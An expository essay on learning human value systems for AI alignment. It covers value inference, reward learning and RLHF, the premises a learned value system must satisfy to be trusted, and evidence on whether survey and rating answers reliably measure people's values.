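# When a value system learned from people can be trusted as a standard for AI

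## Value systems and how they are extracted from people

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a value system describes what a person or group cares about, and how much, precisely enough for a computer to rank options by it. The idea comes up mostly in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people would want. A program that plans car journeys has to trade travel time against fuel, and a program that advises a city council has to trade cost against fairness. Researchers want a standard for judging such trade-offs, and one proposal is to use a value system extracted from people's answers to questions, their observed choices, and the reasons they give.

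*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why it is hard for engineers to write the standard by hand. The precise meaning of a value in a particular setting is hard to express in computable terms, and people weigh the same values differently, so one formula will not suit them all. Surveys help with the second problem, but they need a lot of human moderation, which limits their scale.

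### What a value is

Social psychologists do not agree on what a value is. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) compares ten definitions from that literature, which variously describe values as conceptions, beliefs, principles and convictions. Theorists agree much more about the function of values, which is to guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable or important, for an individual or a group. The paper therefore takes no position on what values are and treats them as abstract concepts that guide behaviour, whose exact meaning shifts with context and over time. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use nearly the same wording. A value is thus an abstract standard, such as fairness or efficiency, that guides how people judge options.

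The abstractness of values causes practical problems. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) gives an example from uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks among their own contacts. A mutual-aid community of single mothers took fairness to mean balanced give and take, because they wanted to keep out members who ask for help and never offer any. A second community, whose volunteers support older people, found that definition unsuitable because older people usually ask for help without volunteering themselves. This community took fairness to mean dividing work evenly among the volunteers. Software that applied the first community's formula to the second would have classed the older people as free riders.

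### Three steps from behaviour to a shared value system

*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "value inference" for finding out which values people hold and how they prioritise them, and splits this into three steps.

The first step is to identify which values are relevant to the decision. Psychologists and ethicists have drawn up general lists of basic human values, but Liscio and colleagues consider these too generic for most applications, and experts compiled them without much participation from the people affected. One alternative is Axies, a method for identifying the values relevant to a particular context. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) report that it yields more context-specific values than the general lists do, and that the results do not depend on who applies it. However, a small group of experts still identifies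 the values, and the public takes part only through the texts those experts analyse.

The second step is to estimate how much each person cares about each value. Questionnaires are the traditional method, but Liscio and colleagues argue that direct questions often get incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not reflect real-life behaviour. They prefer to combine people's actions with the justifications people give. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), Liscio, Siebert and colleagues tried this on a real consultation about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. In April and May 2020, 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policy options. Of these, 876 also explained at least one of their choices, which produced 3,229 written motivations.

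The motivations matter because a choice on its own is ambiguous. Someone who installs solar panels may care about sustainability, saving money, both or neither. The researchers used a language-processing model to detect the values in each text. Where the text and the points suggested different values, some estimation methods prioritised the text, on the philosophical view that a person who has deliberated about a value will mention it when explaining the choice. Methods that dealt with these conflicts matched human evaluators' judgement more closely than methods that did not.

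The last step, aggregation, combines the individual value systems into one for the whole society. There is more than one defensible way to do this, so someone has to choose an ethical principle. A utilitarian rule, in the sense Liscio and colleagues use, selects the consensus closest to the majority, while an egalitarian rule selects the one that minimizes the distance to the person furthest from it.

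Mistakes at different steps can lead to the same final result. Liscio and colleagues imagine a citizen, Amber, who takes part in an online deliberation about COVID-19 rules and whose estimated value system is far from the society's. The list of values may have left out something she cares about, or the software may have misread her behaviour. The aggregation may have gone wrong, making her seem further from the others than she is. She may also simply differ from most people. The final figures do not distinguish these cases, so the framework has software agents ask people like Amber follow-up questions about particular choices.

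These steps correspond only loosely to the simpler division into elicitation, representation and aggregation. Identification and most of estimation are elicitation, which means getting information from people. Aggregation is the same in both schemes. Representation, the form in which the value system is written down (a ranking, a set of weights, a formula), has no step of its own but affects all of them. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that value inference also leaves out learning what each value means in practice. For example, one can know that a traveller puts sustainability first without knowing which of two routes is more sustainable.

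### Groundings, rankings and formulas

The 2026 paper on the value systems of agents fills that gap with definitions that start from a set of options, such as routes, policies or actions, and a list of values, which at this stage are only labels. For each value *v*, an alignment function *A<sub>v</sub>* assigns every option a number for how well it serves that value. Together, the alignment functions for all the values form the grounding function, which specifies how well each option serves each value in a given domain.

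A person's value system is a ranking of the options, built from those scores and from how much each value counts for that person. Formally it is a weak order, meaning that any two options can be compared, ties are allowed, and the ranking is never circular. A value system function assigns each option a number, so that one option's number is at least as high as another's exactly when the person ranks it at least as high. Many functions reproduce the same ranking (doubling every number, for instance, leaves it unchanged), so a learning method can recover any of them and does not need the particular one behind a person's choices.

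Research groups differ on what a value system ranks, and the difference is easy to miss. In the three-step framework it ranks *values*, such as freedom above safety, while in the definitions just given it ranks *options*. From here on, "value system" means a ranking of options, because an AI system's behaviour consists of choices between options, and a ranking of values does not by itself determine any of those choices.

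Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a traveller who can drive through the city centre or take the motorway. The grounding measures two values, efficiency by travel time and sustainability by fuel use. Less of each is better, so the scores are negative and a score nearer zero is better. The city route is short but uses a lot of fuel because of congestion. The motorway takes slightly longer and uses much less fuel. For this traveller, efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability, so the weights are (2, 1).

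| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + 1 × sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The motorway scores higher overall, even though the city route is better on efficiency, which counts double. The motorway scores 0.3 lower on efficiency, which the weight doubles to 0.6, but 0.8 higher on sustainability. A traveller who put efficiency strictly first, and considered fuel only to break a tie on time, would drive through the city. "Efficiency counts double" and "efficiency comes first" are therefore different value systems, but people who hold either one would give the same answer to a survey that asked only which value they find more important. The meaning of "counts double" also depends on the units in which the grounding measures time and fuel, which is one of several limits of weighted sums.

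### Reward functions and policies

So far the journey has been a single choice between two routes. A navigation system can also treat it as a series of choices, one at each junction, which is how much of machine learning handles decisions. A reward function scores each step, and a system trained on it tries to maximize the total. In the route example, every road segment would have an efficiency reward (minus the travel time) and a sustainability reward (minus the fuel). Along the city route, these would add up to −1.8 and −2.0. Weighting the two rewards 2 to 1 on each segment and then adding gives −5.6 again. The order of weighting and adding doesn't matter as long as the value system function is a weighted sum, which is partly why researchers so often assume one.

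A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions or outputs. A navigation system's policy determines which way to turn at each junction, and a chatbot's policy determines how to reply to each message, usually with some randomness. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods in which a system adjusts its policy, often by trial and error, to collect more reward. The reward function scores the actions or outputs that the policy chooses, and either one can be right when the other is wrong.

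Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain a person's observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is the best available by the person's own standards. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe a simple weakness of this method. Suppose a person always picks option *a* when *b* and *c* are also available. Any reward function that ranks *a* highest fits these observations, but they give no evidence of whether the person prefers *b* to *c*. If *a* were unavailable, an AI system would have to guess which of the other two the person prefers.

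### Learning from comparisons

Asking people to compare two options at a time gets around this, because the pairs can include mediocre options as well as the best ones. To get from comparisons to scores, researchers need an assumption about how the two are related, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. If two options have scores *s* and *s′*, the model puts the chance that a person prefers the first at

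exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + exp(*s′*)).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give each option a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring option about 88 per cent. The traveller's two routes are 0.2 apart, so the model predicts that the traveller would pick the motorway in about 55 per cent of comparisons. Dividing both weights by three, so that they add up to one, leaves the ranking unchanged but shrinks the gap, and the predicted share falls to 52 per cent. The sizes of Bradley–Terry scores therefore predict how consistently people choose, which a ranking alone does not. To fit the model, a researcher collects comparisons and adjusts the scores until the predicted chances match the recorded answers as closely as possible.

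Developers have used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to fine-tune large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues describe it as often having two phases. For a chatbot, people first mark the better reply in each of many pairs, and developers fit a reward function to those judgements, commonly with the Bradley–Terry model. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot's policy to produce replies that score well. The result of a single pass through both phases may generalise badly once the system is in use, so some versions keep asking people for new comparisons as the policy changes.

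### Values with and without names

The reward function that RLHF produces gives each reply a single number. None of its components is labelled "honesty" or "kindness", and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that rewards learned from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular human values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes fine-tuning language models on human feedback as an implicit aggregation of many people's values and preferences. This aggregation follows a voting rule that nobody has to choose deliberately.

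An explicit value system takes more work to learn. The method in the 2026 paper on agents does it in two stages. In the first, experts compare options on one value at a time, judging, for example, which of two trips is more sustainable and by how much. A variant of the Bradley–Terry procedure turns their answers into the grounding function. In the second, inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights on those values that best explain how a given person behaves.

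One test simulated a fire in a high-rise building and used two values, professionalism and proximity, where proximity means saving as many lives as possible, whatever the conditions. Evacuating the occupants scores high on proximity, but it can score low on professionalism when the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the state of the building. From 10,000 compared pairs of action sequences, the method learned groundings good enough to recover each simulated firefighter's weights to within about 0.002, and the resulting rankings agreed with the true ones in more than 99 per cent of test pairs. The algorithm performed well in this test, but the results are weak evidence about people, because the researchers gave the simulated firefighters value systems of exactly the form the method assumes and calculated the weights from the firefighters' full policies instead of from a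 limited sample of observed behaviour.

The extra work produces a value system that people can inspect and dispute. If travellers complain about a route planner with an explicit value system, its designers can check whether they measured fuel badly or gave efficiency too much weight, and fix either one without changing the other. With a single unlabelled score, they can only see that it is wrong and collect more comparisons. But the explicit method requires somebody to name the relevant values beforehand, and it assumes that everyone involved understands them in roughly the same way, which the two uHelp communities did not. RLHF needs neither the list nor the shared understanding, and its reward function can pick up considerations that nobody thought to list. Even with explicit values, a score labelled "fairness" measures fairness only as well as the comparisons it was learned from.

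Despite these differences, both kinds of object come from people's choices and judgements, and both can serve as an alignment criterion, the standard people use to judge an AI's behaviour or to train it. Osman and d'Inverno's work with doctors at the Hospital del Mar in Barcelona is an example of judging, though of human decisions rather than an AI's. They have formalised four values from medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and are developing software that gives feedback on how well medical decisions accord with them. RLHF is an example of training. The same learned object can be used for either purpose. For example, engineers could use the traveller's formula to grade a navigation app's suggestions or as the reward function when training the app.

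## What it would mean for a learned value system to be sound

In logic, an argument is sound if it is valid (its conclusion must be true if its premises are) and its premises are true. AI researchers do not seem to have an established equivalent for value systems. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers, starting from a literature search that ran to November 2023. They found that even the definitions of "value alignment" were diverse and often shallow, and that some papers gave none.

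Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, come closest, with six criteria for an alignment target, a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective. The people affected should endorse the target's values and be able to inspect it, and well-funded outsiders should have difficulty influencing it. It should also give specific guidance, carry over to new situations, and yield wiser values as more people take part. Several of these criteria matter for soundness, but a target could do well on all six and still cause harm once a developer trains a system on it, a stage the paper leaves to future work. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues name three desirable properties of a society's learned value system: grounding coherency, representativeness and conciseness. These also leave open whether anyone should act on the value system.

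Educational testing offers a more useful model. A school that admits pupils by test score relies on assumptions about what the answers show and what the score is good for. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) asks testers to state these assumptions by writing out the whole argument that leads from the pupils' responses to the interpretation and use of the scores. For Kane, validation means evaluating whether that argument is coherent and complete, and whether its inferences and assumptions are plausible.

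By the same approach, a learned value system is sound for a given use when the assumptions behind every step hold and together justify that use. This is a working definition, and "sound" is not a standard term in the field.

### Six premises

Suppose a developer wants to use a learned value system as an alignment criterion. The argument for doing so has six premises:

1. The data are evidence of people's values.
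2. The data, together with the assumptions used to interpret them, single out those values closely enough.
3. The mathematical form of the value system can express them.
4. The rule that combines different people's values is justified.
5. Values combined in this way ought to guide the AI.
6. The error that remains is harmless once a system optimises.

If all of these are true, the developer may judge the AI by the learned value system or train the AI on it. Phrases like "closely enough" and "harmless" have no fixed meaning, so somebody has to decide how much error is acceptable for each use.

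Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones. For example, the question about mathematical form is whether a formula could express people's values if the researchers had found them. The probabilities therefore multiply, so someone who is 90 per cent confident of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 53 per cent confident that all six hold.

Cizek would probably object to putting all this under one word. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, he argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for using it, and that this has held back both theory and practice. His objection has some force here too, because a survey expert can help establish that the data are evidence of values but has no special authority on whether those values should guide an AI. But a developer deciding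 whether to deploy a system needs to settle both questions, so the sensible compromise is to keep one word for the overall verdict and, when the verdict is negative, to say which premise failed.

### How one false premise defeats the conclusion

A city might survey drivers about fuel and travel time using interviewers who wear the badges of an environmental charity. If the drivers all exaggerate their concern for sustainability in a consistent way to please the interviewers, the software will find clear weights. But even if every later step is faultless, those weights will describe the impression that drivers wanted to make, because the data were not evidence of their values.

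Even good evidence about a person's choices can fit many different weightings of their values. In the route example, the motorway scores higher whenever efficiency counts less than about 2.7 times as much as sustainability. If a traveller always picks the higher-scoring route, and always takes the motorway, an observer learns only that the traveller's ratio of efficiency weight to sustainability weight is below about 2.7. That is enough to plan the same journey again, but it may not be enough to plan a different one. Suppose that on another journey the motorway is again 0.3 worse on efficiency but only 0.5 better on sustainability. It now scores higher only if the ratio is below about 1.7, so a traveller with a ratio of 1 should take it and one with a ratio of 2 should not. Both ratios fit the earlier choices, so the observer cannot tell which route this traveller should take.

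Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same ambiguity for reward functions in general. They also point out that the data may single out the wrong answer if the assumed link between values and behaviour is wrong. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, analyse one such case. What people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation, so a method that ignores those concepts can go systematically wrong. For instance, it might infer that a driver rejected a bypass when the driver had never thought of it as a way into town.

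The form can also fail on its own. A traveller who puts efficiency, measured by travel time, strictly first might explain this clearly to a researcher whose software accepts only fixed weights. Whatever weight the researcher picks, a large enough saving in fuel will outweigh a small enough loss of time, and the software will then recommend a route the traveller would refuse.

When a value system is learned from more than one person, the rule for combining their values matters. Suppose a route planner learns every driver's value system correctly, then averages them, weighting each driver by the number of trips recorded. A taxi driver may then count as much as fifty occasional drivers, without any justification for the extra weight.

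The premise about what ought to guide the AI can fail even when the measurement and the combining rule are sound. For example, a letting agency might learn the preferences of everyone in a town, immigrants included, give each person equal weight, and find that the majority would rather not have immigrant neighbours. The finding is accurate, but it does not show that the agency's software should turn immigrants away. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim and Donaldson (2018) warn against this kind of inference from what people value to what an AI should do, which they discuss as the naturalistic fallacy.

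Finally, suppose the planner's fuel figures are accurate for every road except a few farm tracks, where the database wrongly lists fuel use as zero. No driver in the data used these tracks, so the formula scores ordinary journeys almost perfectly. The error does harm only when a planner searches all possible routes for the highest score, because it will then find the farm tracks and send people down them.

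The premises also affect one another, because the later steps determine how much error the early ones can contain. Liscio and colleagues note that a single false report can significantly change a consensus reached under an egalitarian rule, which protects the person furthest from the consensus. A survey accurate enough for a majority rule may therefore be too inaccurate for an egalitarian one.

Good results don't prove that a learned value system is sound, just as an argument with a false premise can reach a true conclusion by luck. The city's exaggerated survey might still lead to good routes. Bad results don't prove that a system is unsound either. Großmann (2026) argues this about alignment in general in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. An aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. If people decide what the target was only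 after seeing the outcome, they can describe almost any harm as unintended. Großmann compares this to negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. For soundness, too, the developer should state the use and the tolerable error beforehand.

### Verification and validation

Liscio and colleagues take two checks that engineers already use on finished systems and apply them to value inference. Verification tests whether the processes operate as intended, and validation tests whether the system operates to its users' satisfaction.

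The firefighter simulation described earlier was a verification, because the researchers already knew the weights the method had to recover. According to McKinlay and colleagues, most evaluations in the field are simulations or theoretical proofs, few tests involve people, and researchers lack shared baseline scenarios for comparing methods. A simulation cannot show that people's answers are evidence of their values, or that those values should guide anything.

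*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) separates two things that programmers can try to prove about an ethical reasoning system. The first is that it is implemented correctly, which often means that it always picks the least unethical action according to the theory it contains. The second is that it contains the right rules. To prove this, programmers need specific scenarios in which they already know the right action. The programmers of a smart-home system, for instance, tried to verify that it always chose to evacuate when there was a fire, whatever the time of day. Such tests check more than the code, but they cover only the scenarios that someone thought of. They also work best when everyone agrees on the answer, and those are the cases where a learned value system is least needed.

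Asking people whether they accept the result seems to fill the gap. Klingefjord and colleagues did this with a representative sample of 500 Americans. A chatbot asked participants what mattered in responding to three deliberately divisive prompts, including a request for advice about abortion. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in a given context, and the researchers combined the judgements into a "moral graph". Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest.

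These figures are impressive for such a divisive subject, and they count in favour of the process. They are weaker evidence of what an AI would do with the graph, because the researchers had not yet trained one on it. People can also approve of a system that misstates their values, a possibility that *Specifying Agent Ethics* takes seriously even for systems with explicit, written rules. For example, someone who approves a formula for route planning has probably not worked out what it recommends on every journey.

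Passing both checks is still not enough. The letting agency's software might run exactly as intended and satisfy most of the town, and still be wrong to use. Knowing when to stop is also difficult in practice. Liscio and colleagues say that somebody must decide when the results are satisfactory enough to put into practice, and they call finding the criterion a significant research challenge. They suggest looking at whether people endorse each step, how much time and effort the process demands of them, and whether the results have stopped changing. But results can stop changing and still be wrong if the interviewers keep wearing the same badges.

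### Soundness for one use and not another

Skalse and Abate explain why the correctness of a reward function depends on what it is used for. When engineers use inverse reinforcement learning to imitate someone's behaviour, the inferred preferences don't need to match the person's real intentions, as long as they help with the imitation. But the match is crucial when the aim is to find out what the person wants.

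Suppose a learned reward function gives points for driving on wide roads with blue signs. It might reproduce a motorway driver's habits very well, but it would be useless for advising the same driver about a train, because the driver cared only about fuel and time. For imitation, the data need to identify only the driver's behaviour. Some of the other questions still apply, though, because an accurate imitation of a reckless driver is also reckless.

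Using a value system to judge also differs from using it to train. If a city used the formula with the faulty fuel figures to grade the routes drivers already take, the farm tracks would hardly matter, but they would matter a great deal if it used the formula to train a planner. The line between the two uses is not sharp, because a developer who only grades versions of a system but always keeps the one with the best grade is also optimising.

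Older work in philosophy supports tying justification to a purpose. Hartley (1975) compared two accounts of how to justify value judgements. In the first, taken from Kurt Baier, people can fully justify a judgement about how useful an object is by showing that the object meets the criteria and that it must meet them to serve its purpose. Other value judgements fit the second account, from Paul Taylor, in which people can prove a judgement correct only from within the perspective of a way of life and cannot justify adopting that perspective. A route planner with an agreed purpose is close to Baier's case. A system that helps to decide what a city should care about is closer to Taylor's, so the premise that the learned values ought to guide the AI may never have a complete justification.

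A learned value system can also stop being sound when circumstances or people's values change. McKinlay and colleagues describe a care robot that may need different priorities when it moves from a patient's room to one with the patient's family, while users' goals change more slowly and a society's values change over years or centuries. Großmann adds that AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them, which he calls performative target shift. If the planner recommended motorways for ten years, travellers might come to prefer them. A new survey would then show that the planner matches travellers' values, partly because the planner had influenced those values.

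### Whether there is a fact to match

Much of this discussion assumes that a learned value system can be wrong about something. The simulated firefighters had true weights, and Skalse and Abate write about a person's true preferences and intentions. It is much less clear whether a real traveller has true relative weights for efficiency and sustainability.

A realist says that there are facts about value. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) asks whether an agent should do what I intend or what is good for me. Klingefjord and colleagues quote his definition of values as facts about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted, though they find it too vague to put into practice. If values are facts of this kind, a learned value system is sound when it matches them closely enough. This is harder than matching what people value, because an entire population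 could be mistaken, and a perfect record of its values would reproduce the mistake. No one can collect the facts directly, either. McKinlay and colleagues report that Gabriel suggests an AI would have to align with beliefs about value instead of with value itself.

Under a more modest realism, people have definite values before anyone asks about them, but those values need not be good. The premises about evidence and about singling out the values then mean that the learned system should match what was already in the person's mind. The letting agency example shows why such a match would not settle what the AI ought to do.

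The main challenge to modest realism comes from psychologists and decision researchers who have found that equivalent ways of asking a question can produce different answers. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) conclude that people often construct their preferences when they are asked a valuation question. They liken measurement to architecture, which builds something, rather than archaeology, which uncovers something that already exists. A preference can be badly constructed even if there was no earlier preference for it to match. They therefore offer a "building code", guidelines for avoiding known faults in how people construct preferences, and say that the code must depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction.

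On this view, a learned value system is sound if the way people were asked about their values helped them form those values well. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes an early attempt to put the building code into practice. Two managers of oyster habitats learned the methods and practised them on a familiar decision before using them on the real problem. The researchers wanted to reduce the prominence effect, in which people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between options than when they adjust one option to equal another. The resulting weights appeared to be free of this effect, but a test with two participants shows little more than that the approach is workable.

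Well-conducted procedures may also produce different results. Two careful interviews with the same traveller might produce ratios of 1.5 and 2.5, with no fact about which is right. The difference doesn't change the recommendation for the original journey, because the motorway scores higher at both ratios. For the second journey, where the dividing line is about 1.7, the two ratios lead to different routes. So on the constructed view, a learned value system can be sound for the choices where all well-conducted procedures lead to the same recommendation. Where they don't, it is probably right to ask the traveller, since any recommendation would reflect the method as much as the person.

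Some researchers go further and propose that AI systems should learn values without assuming any ground truth. They point out that people behave acceptably without a complete and final ethics, and that a rule such as "be kind" gives way to blunt honesty in some situations. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, has sketched a procedure in which designers begin with several rough collections of AI systems that they expect to behave acceptably on a task, each with a rough way of ranking its members. Systems drawn from these collections then propose new collections and rankings, and the process repeats until another round makes no difference. No standard is final, because the designers can always run another round.

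Here soundness has to be a property of the process, which should produce acceptable behaviour now and remain open to correction. But the process can still settle on bad values, because the outcome depends on the designers' first judgements about what is acceptable. If those judgements are poor, the stability of the outcome is no reason to trust it.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes approaches that avoid choosing between these views. They restrict how people represent values without imposing one vision of the good life. In one approach, the restrictions work like a grammar, which makes meaningful statements possible without determining what anyone says. Others require each value to be connected to real human situations and practices, or test it for some basic fitness that nobody disputes. Such checks could reject some bad candidates whether or not there is a ground truth about values,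 although many incompatible value systems would presumably pass them.

Another response is to ask for principles that come from a fair process instead of a single correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one value system is right, but objects that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. He is right, but the move may still be worthwhile, since people who disagree about abortion can sometimes agree on how to hold a vote. Someone must still defend the combining rule and the claim that its results ought to guide the AI.

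## Whether people's answers measure their values

The argument for using a learned value system assumes that the data are evidence of people's values. When the data are answers to questions, this is a claim about measurement, a kind that psychologists have long tested. They distinguish the construct they want to measure from the indicator they can record. If the construct is a driver's concern for sustainability, the indicator might be a tick beside "very important". The tick may reflect that concern, but it may also reflect the wording of the question or a wish to please the interviewer. The driver may also be trying to sway the system that developers will build from the answers, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) points out.

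Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that AI researchers have put far more work into processing people's answers than into checking what the answers measure. They argue that the check has to come first, because some answers may not express preferences at all.

### Reliability, validity and invariance

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result. The classical model in psychology treats each answer *X* as a true score *T* plus a random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in answers that comes from true scores:

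reliability = var(*T*) / var(*X*).

Researchers often estimate a survey's reliability by asking the same people the same question twice and correlating the answers. The name "true score" is misleading, because the true score, *T*, is only the average answer a person would give if asked endlessly under the same conditions. If interviewers wearing an environmental charity's badges push every answer up by a point, that point becomes part of *T*, and the survey can still be perfectly reliable.

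People's answers have construct validity when they reflect the values they are meant to measure and not something else. No single number measures this, so researchers look for several signs. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, genuine preferences tend to be stable over time, stay the same when a question is reworded, predict what the person does, and fit the person's related attitudes.

Stability alone can mislead. Among annotators, the people who rate a chatbot's replies for developers, one might take "helpful" to mean informative and another might take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could give the same ratings month after month while rating different things. This is a failure of measurement invariance, the condition that the same answer indicates the same thing in different groups. Formally, for people who hold a value equally strongly, their group should make no difference to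 how they answer:

P(answer | strength of value, group) = P(answer | strength of value).

Survey researchers usually test this with a linear model:

answer = *τ* + *λ* × strength of value + error.

The loading *λ* is how much the answer rises as the value gets stronger, and the intercept *τ* is the expected answer when the value's strength is zero. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes three levels of invariance. Configural invariance requires the same pattern of loadings in every group, so that the same questions go with the same values. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well.

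Suppose drivers in two towns have the same loading of 1, but the intercept is 3 in one town and 2 in the other because people in the first town politely exaggerate more. Two drivers, one from each town, whose concern for sustainability is 2 on the underlying scale will answer 5 and 4. Metric invariance holds, so a researcher can still compare how concern for sustainability relates to income in the two towns. Comparing the towns' average concern requires scalar invariance, and without it the researcher would mistake the difference in exaggeration for a difference in values. Any method that combines value systems by comparing how much different people care also requires scalar invariance.

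### Schwartz's values across countries

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values, among them security, benevolence and self-direction. In his Portrait Values Questionnaire, respondents read short descriptions of people and say how much each person is like them. The European Social Survey includes a 21-item version, so researchers can compare answers across many countries.

The results are mixed. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) reports that researchers had come to consider invariance unrealistic across many countries and years, and that those who tested for it often failed to find it at the higher levels. *A Threat to the Occident?* compares the values of Muslim immigrants with those of Christian and non-religious natives. It covers Belgium, Germany, France and Sweden because earlier tests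 found the same value structure in those four countries but not in all the countries surveyed. It also covers only six of the ten values, partly because the statistical model breaks down with too many at once.

*Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of many instruments, is more encouraging. It reports partial scalar invariance for three of Schwartz's four broad categories of values: self-transcendence, self-enhancement and conservation. "Partial" means loadings and intercepts match across cultures for some items but not all. The fourth, openness to change, reaches only metric invariance, so the review advises against comparing cultures on it. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the dominant instrument for moral values, has not reached scalar invariance, so the review also advises against comparing average scores on it.

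Even the favourable results have limited use for AI. Conservation combines security, conformity and tradition, but a system that advises a city council may have to choose between them. The tests also concern groups, and a questionnaire that compares two countries' averages fairly can still measure an individual's values badly.

### Asking the same question again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how reliably people answer a question with obvious moral weight. Participants saw descriptions of two fictional patients and chose which one should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of the two experiments, the patients could differ in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours they could work afterwards and weight. Participants could take part in ten sessions of 60 questions over two weeks. Six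 pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, in a changing order that made them harder to recognise.

The analysis included the 52 of 82 recruits who answered enough questions. Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five participants never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. Across both experiments, the researchers estimated that people changed their answers to controversial pairs around 10 to 18 per cent of the time on average. Measuring how often people give their usual answer makes them look steadier than they are, because someone who tossed a coin would still give their more frequent answer at least half the time.

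The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Predictions from models of the same person in different sessions matched on about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 73 per cent for models of different people. This small gap understates how much more participants resembled their earlier selves than strangers, because the models of different people were fitted to all their sessions and so had more data. A single session is also little data to fit a model to. When the researchers simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, predictions from different sessions matched on only 89 per cent of pairs.

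In a larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found similar figures. The 404 people they analysed completed three to five sessions and changed their answers 6 to 20 per cent of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Gross carelessness probably explains little of this, because all 404 had passed the attention checks, while about a thousand others had failed them or stopped returning.

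Ratings of chatbots can be much less steady. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated and near-identical items in two existing datasets. In one, an annotator rated the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and the chatbot offered help, three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. In the other, annotators scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Scores for two prompts with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

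This inconsistency did not simply average out, because removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated content about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half. Part of that difference may be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

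Some developers now keep only the more consistent answers or give them more weight. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons of chatbot replies after three days. Judgements that one reply was "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" judgements to test their models. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots' social behaviour, gives more weight to annotators whose repeated answers match. Both methods reduce noise, but they also lose information about people's values. As Boerstler and colleagues point out, the difficult cases are the most informative about where a person draws the line. A traveller who prefers a route that is faster and also uses less fuel reveals nothing about how much fuel an extra minute is worth to them. Weighting by consistency also gives less influence to people who are torn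 or have reconsidered.

### When the method changes the answer

Repeating a question cannot show whether a different kind of question would have produced a conflicting answer. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. Participants chose between pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest win and the other with a lower chance of a bigger win. Later they put a price on each bet separately. Those who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

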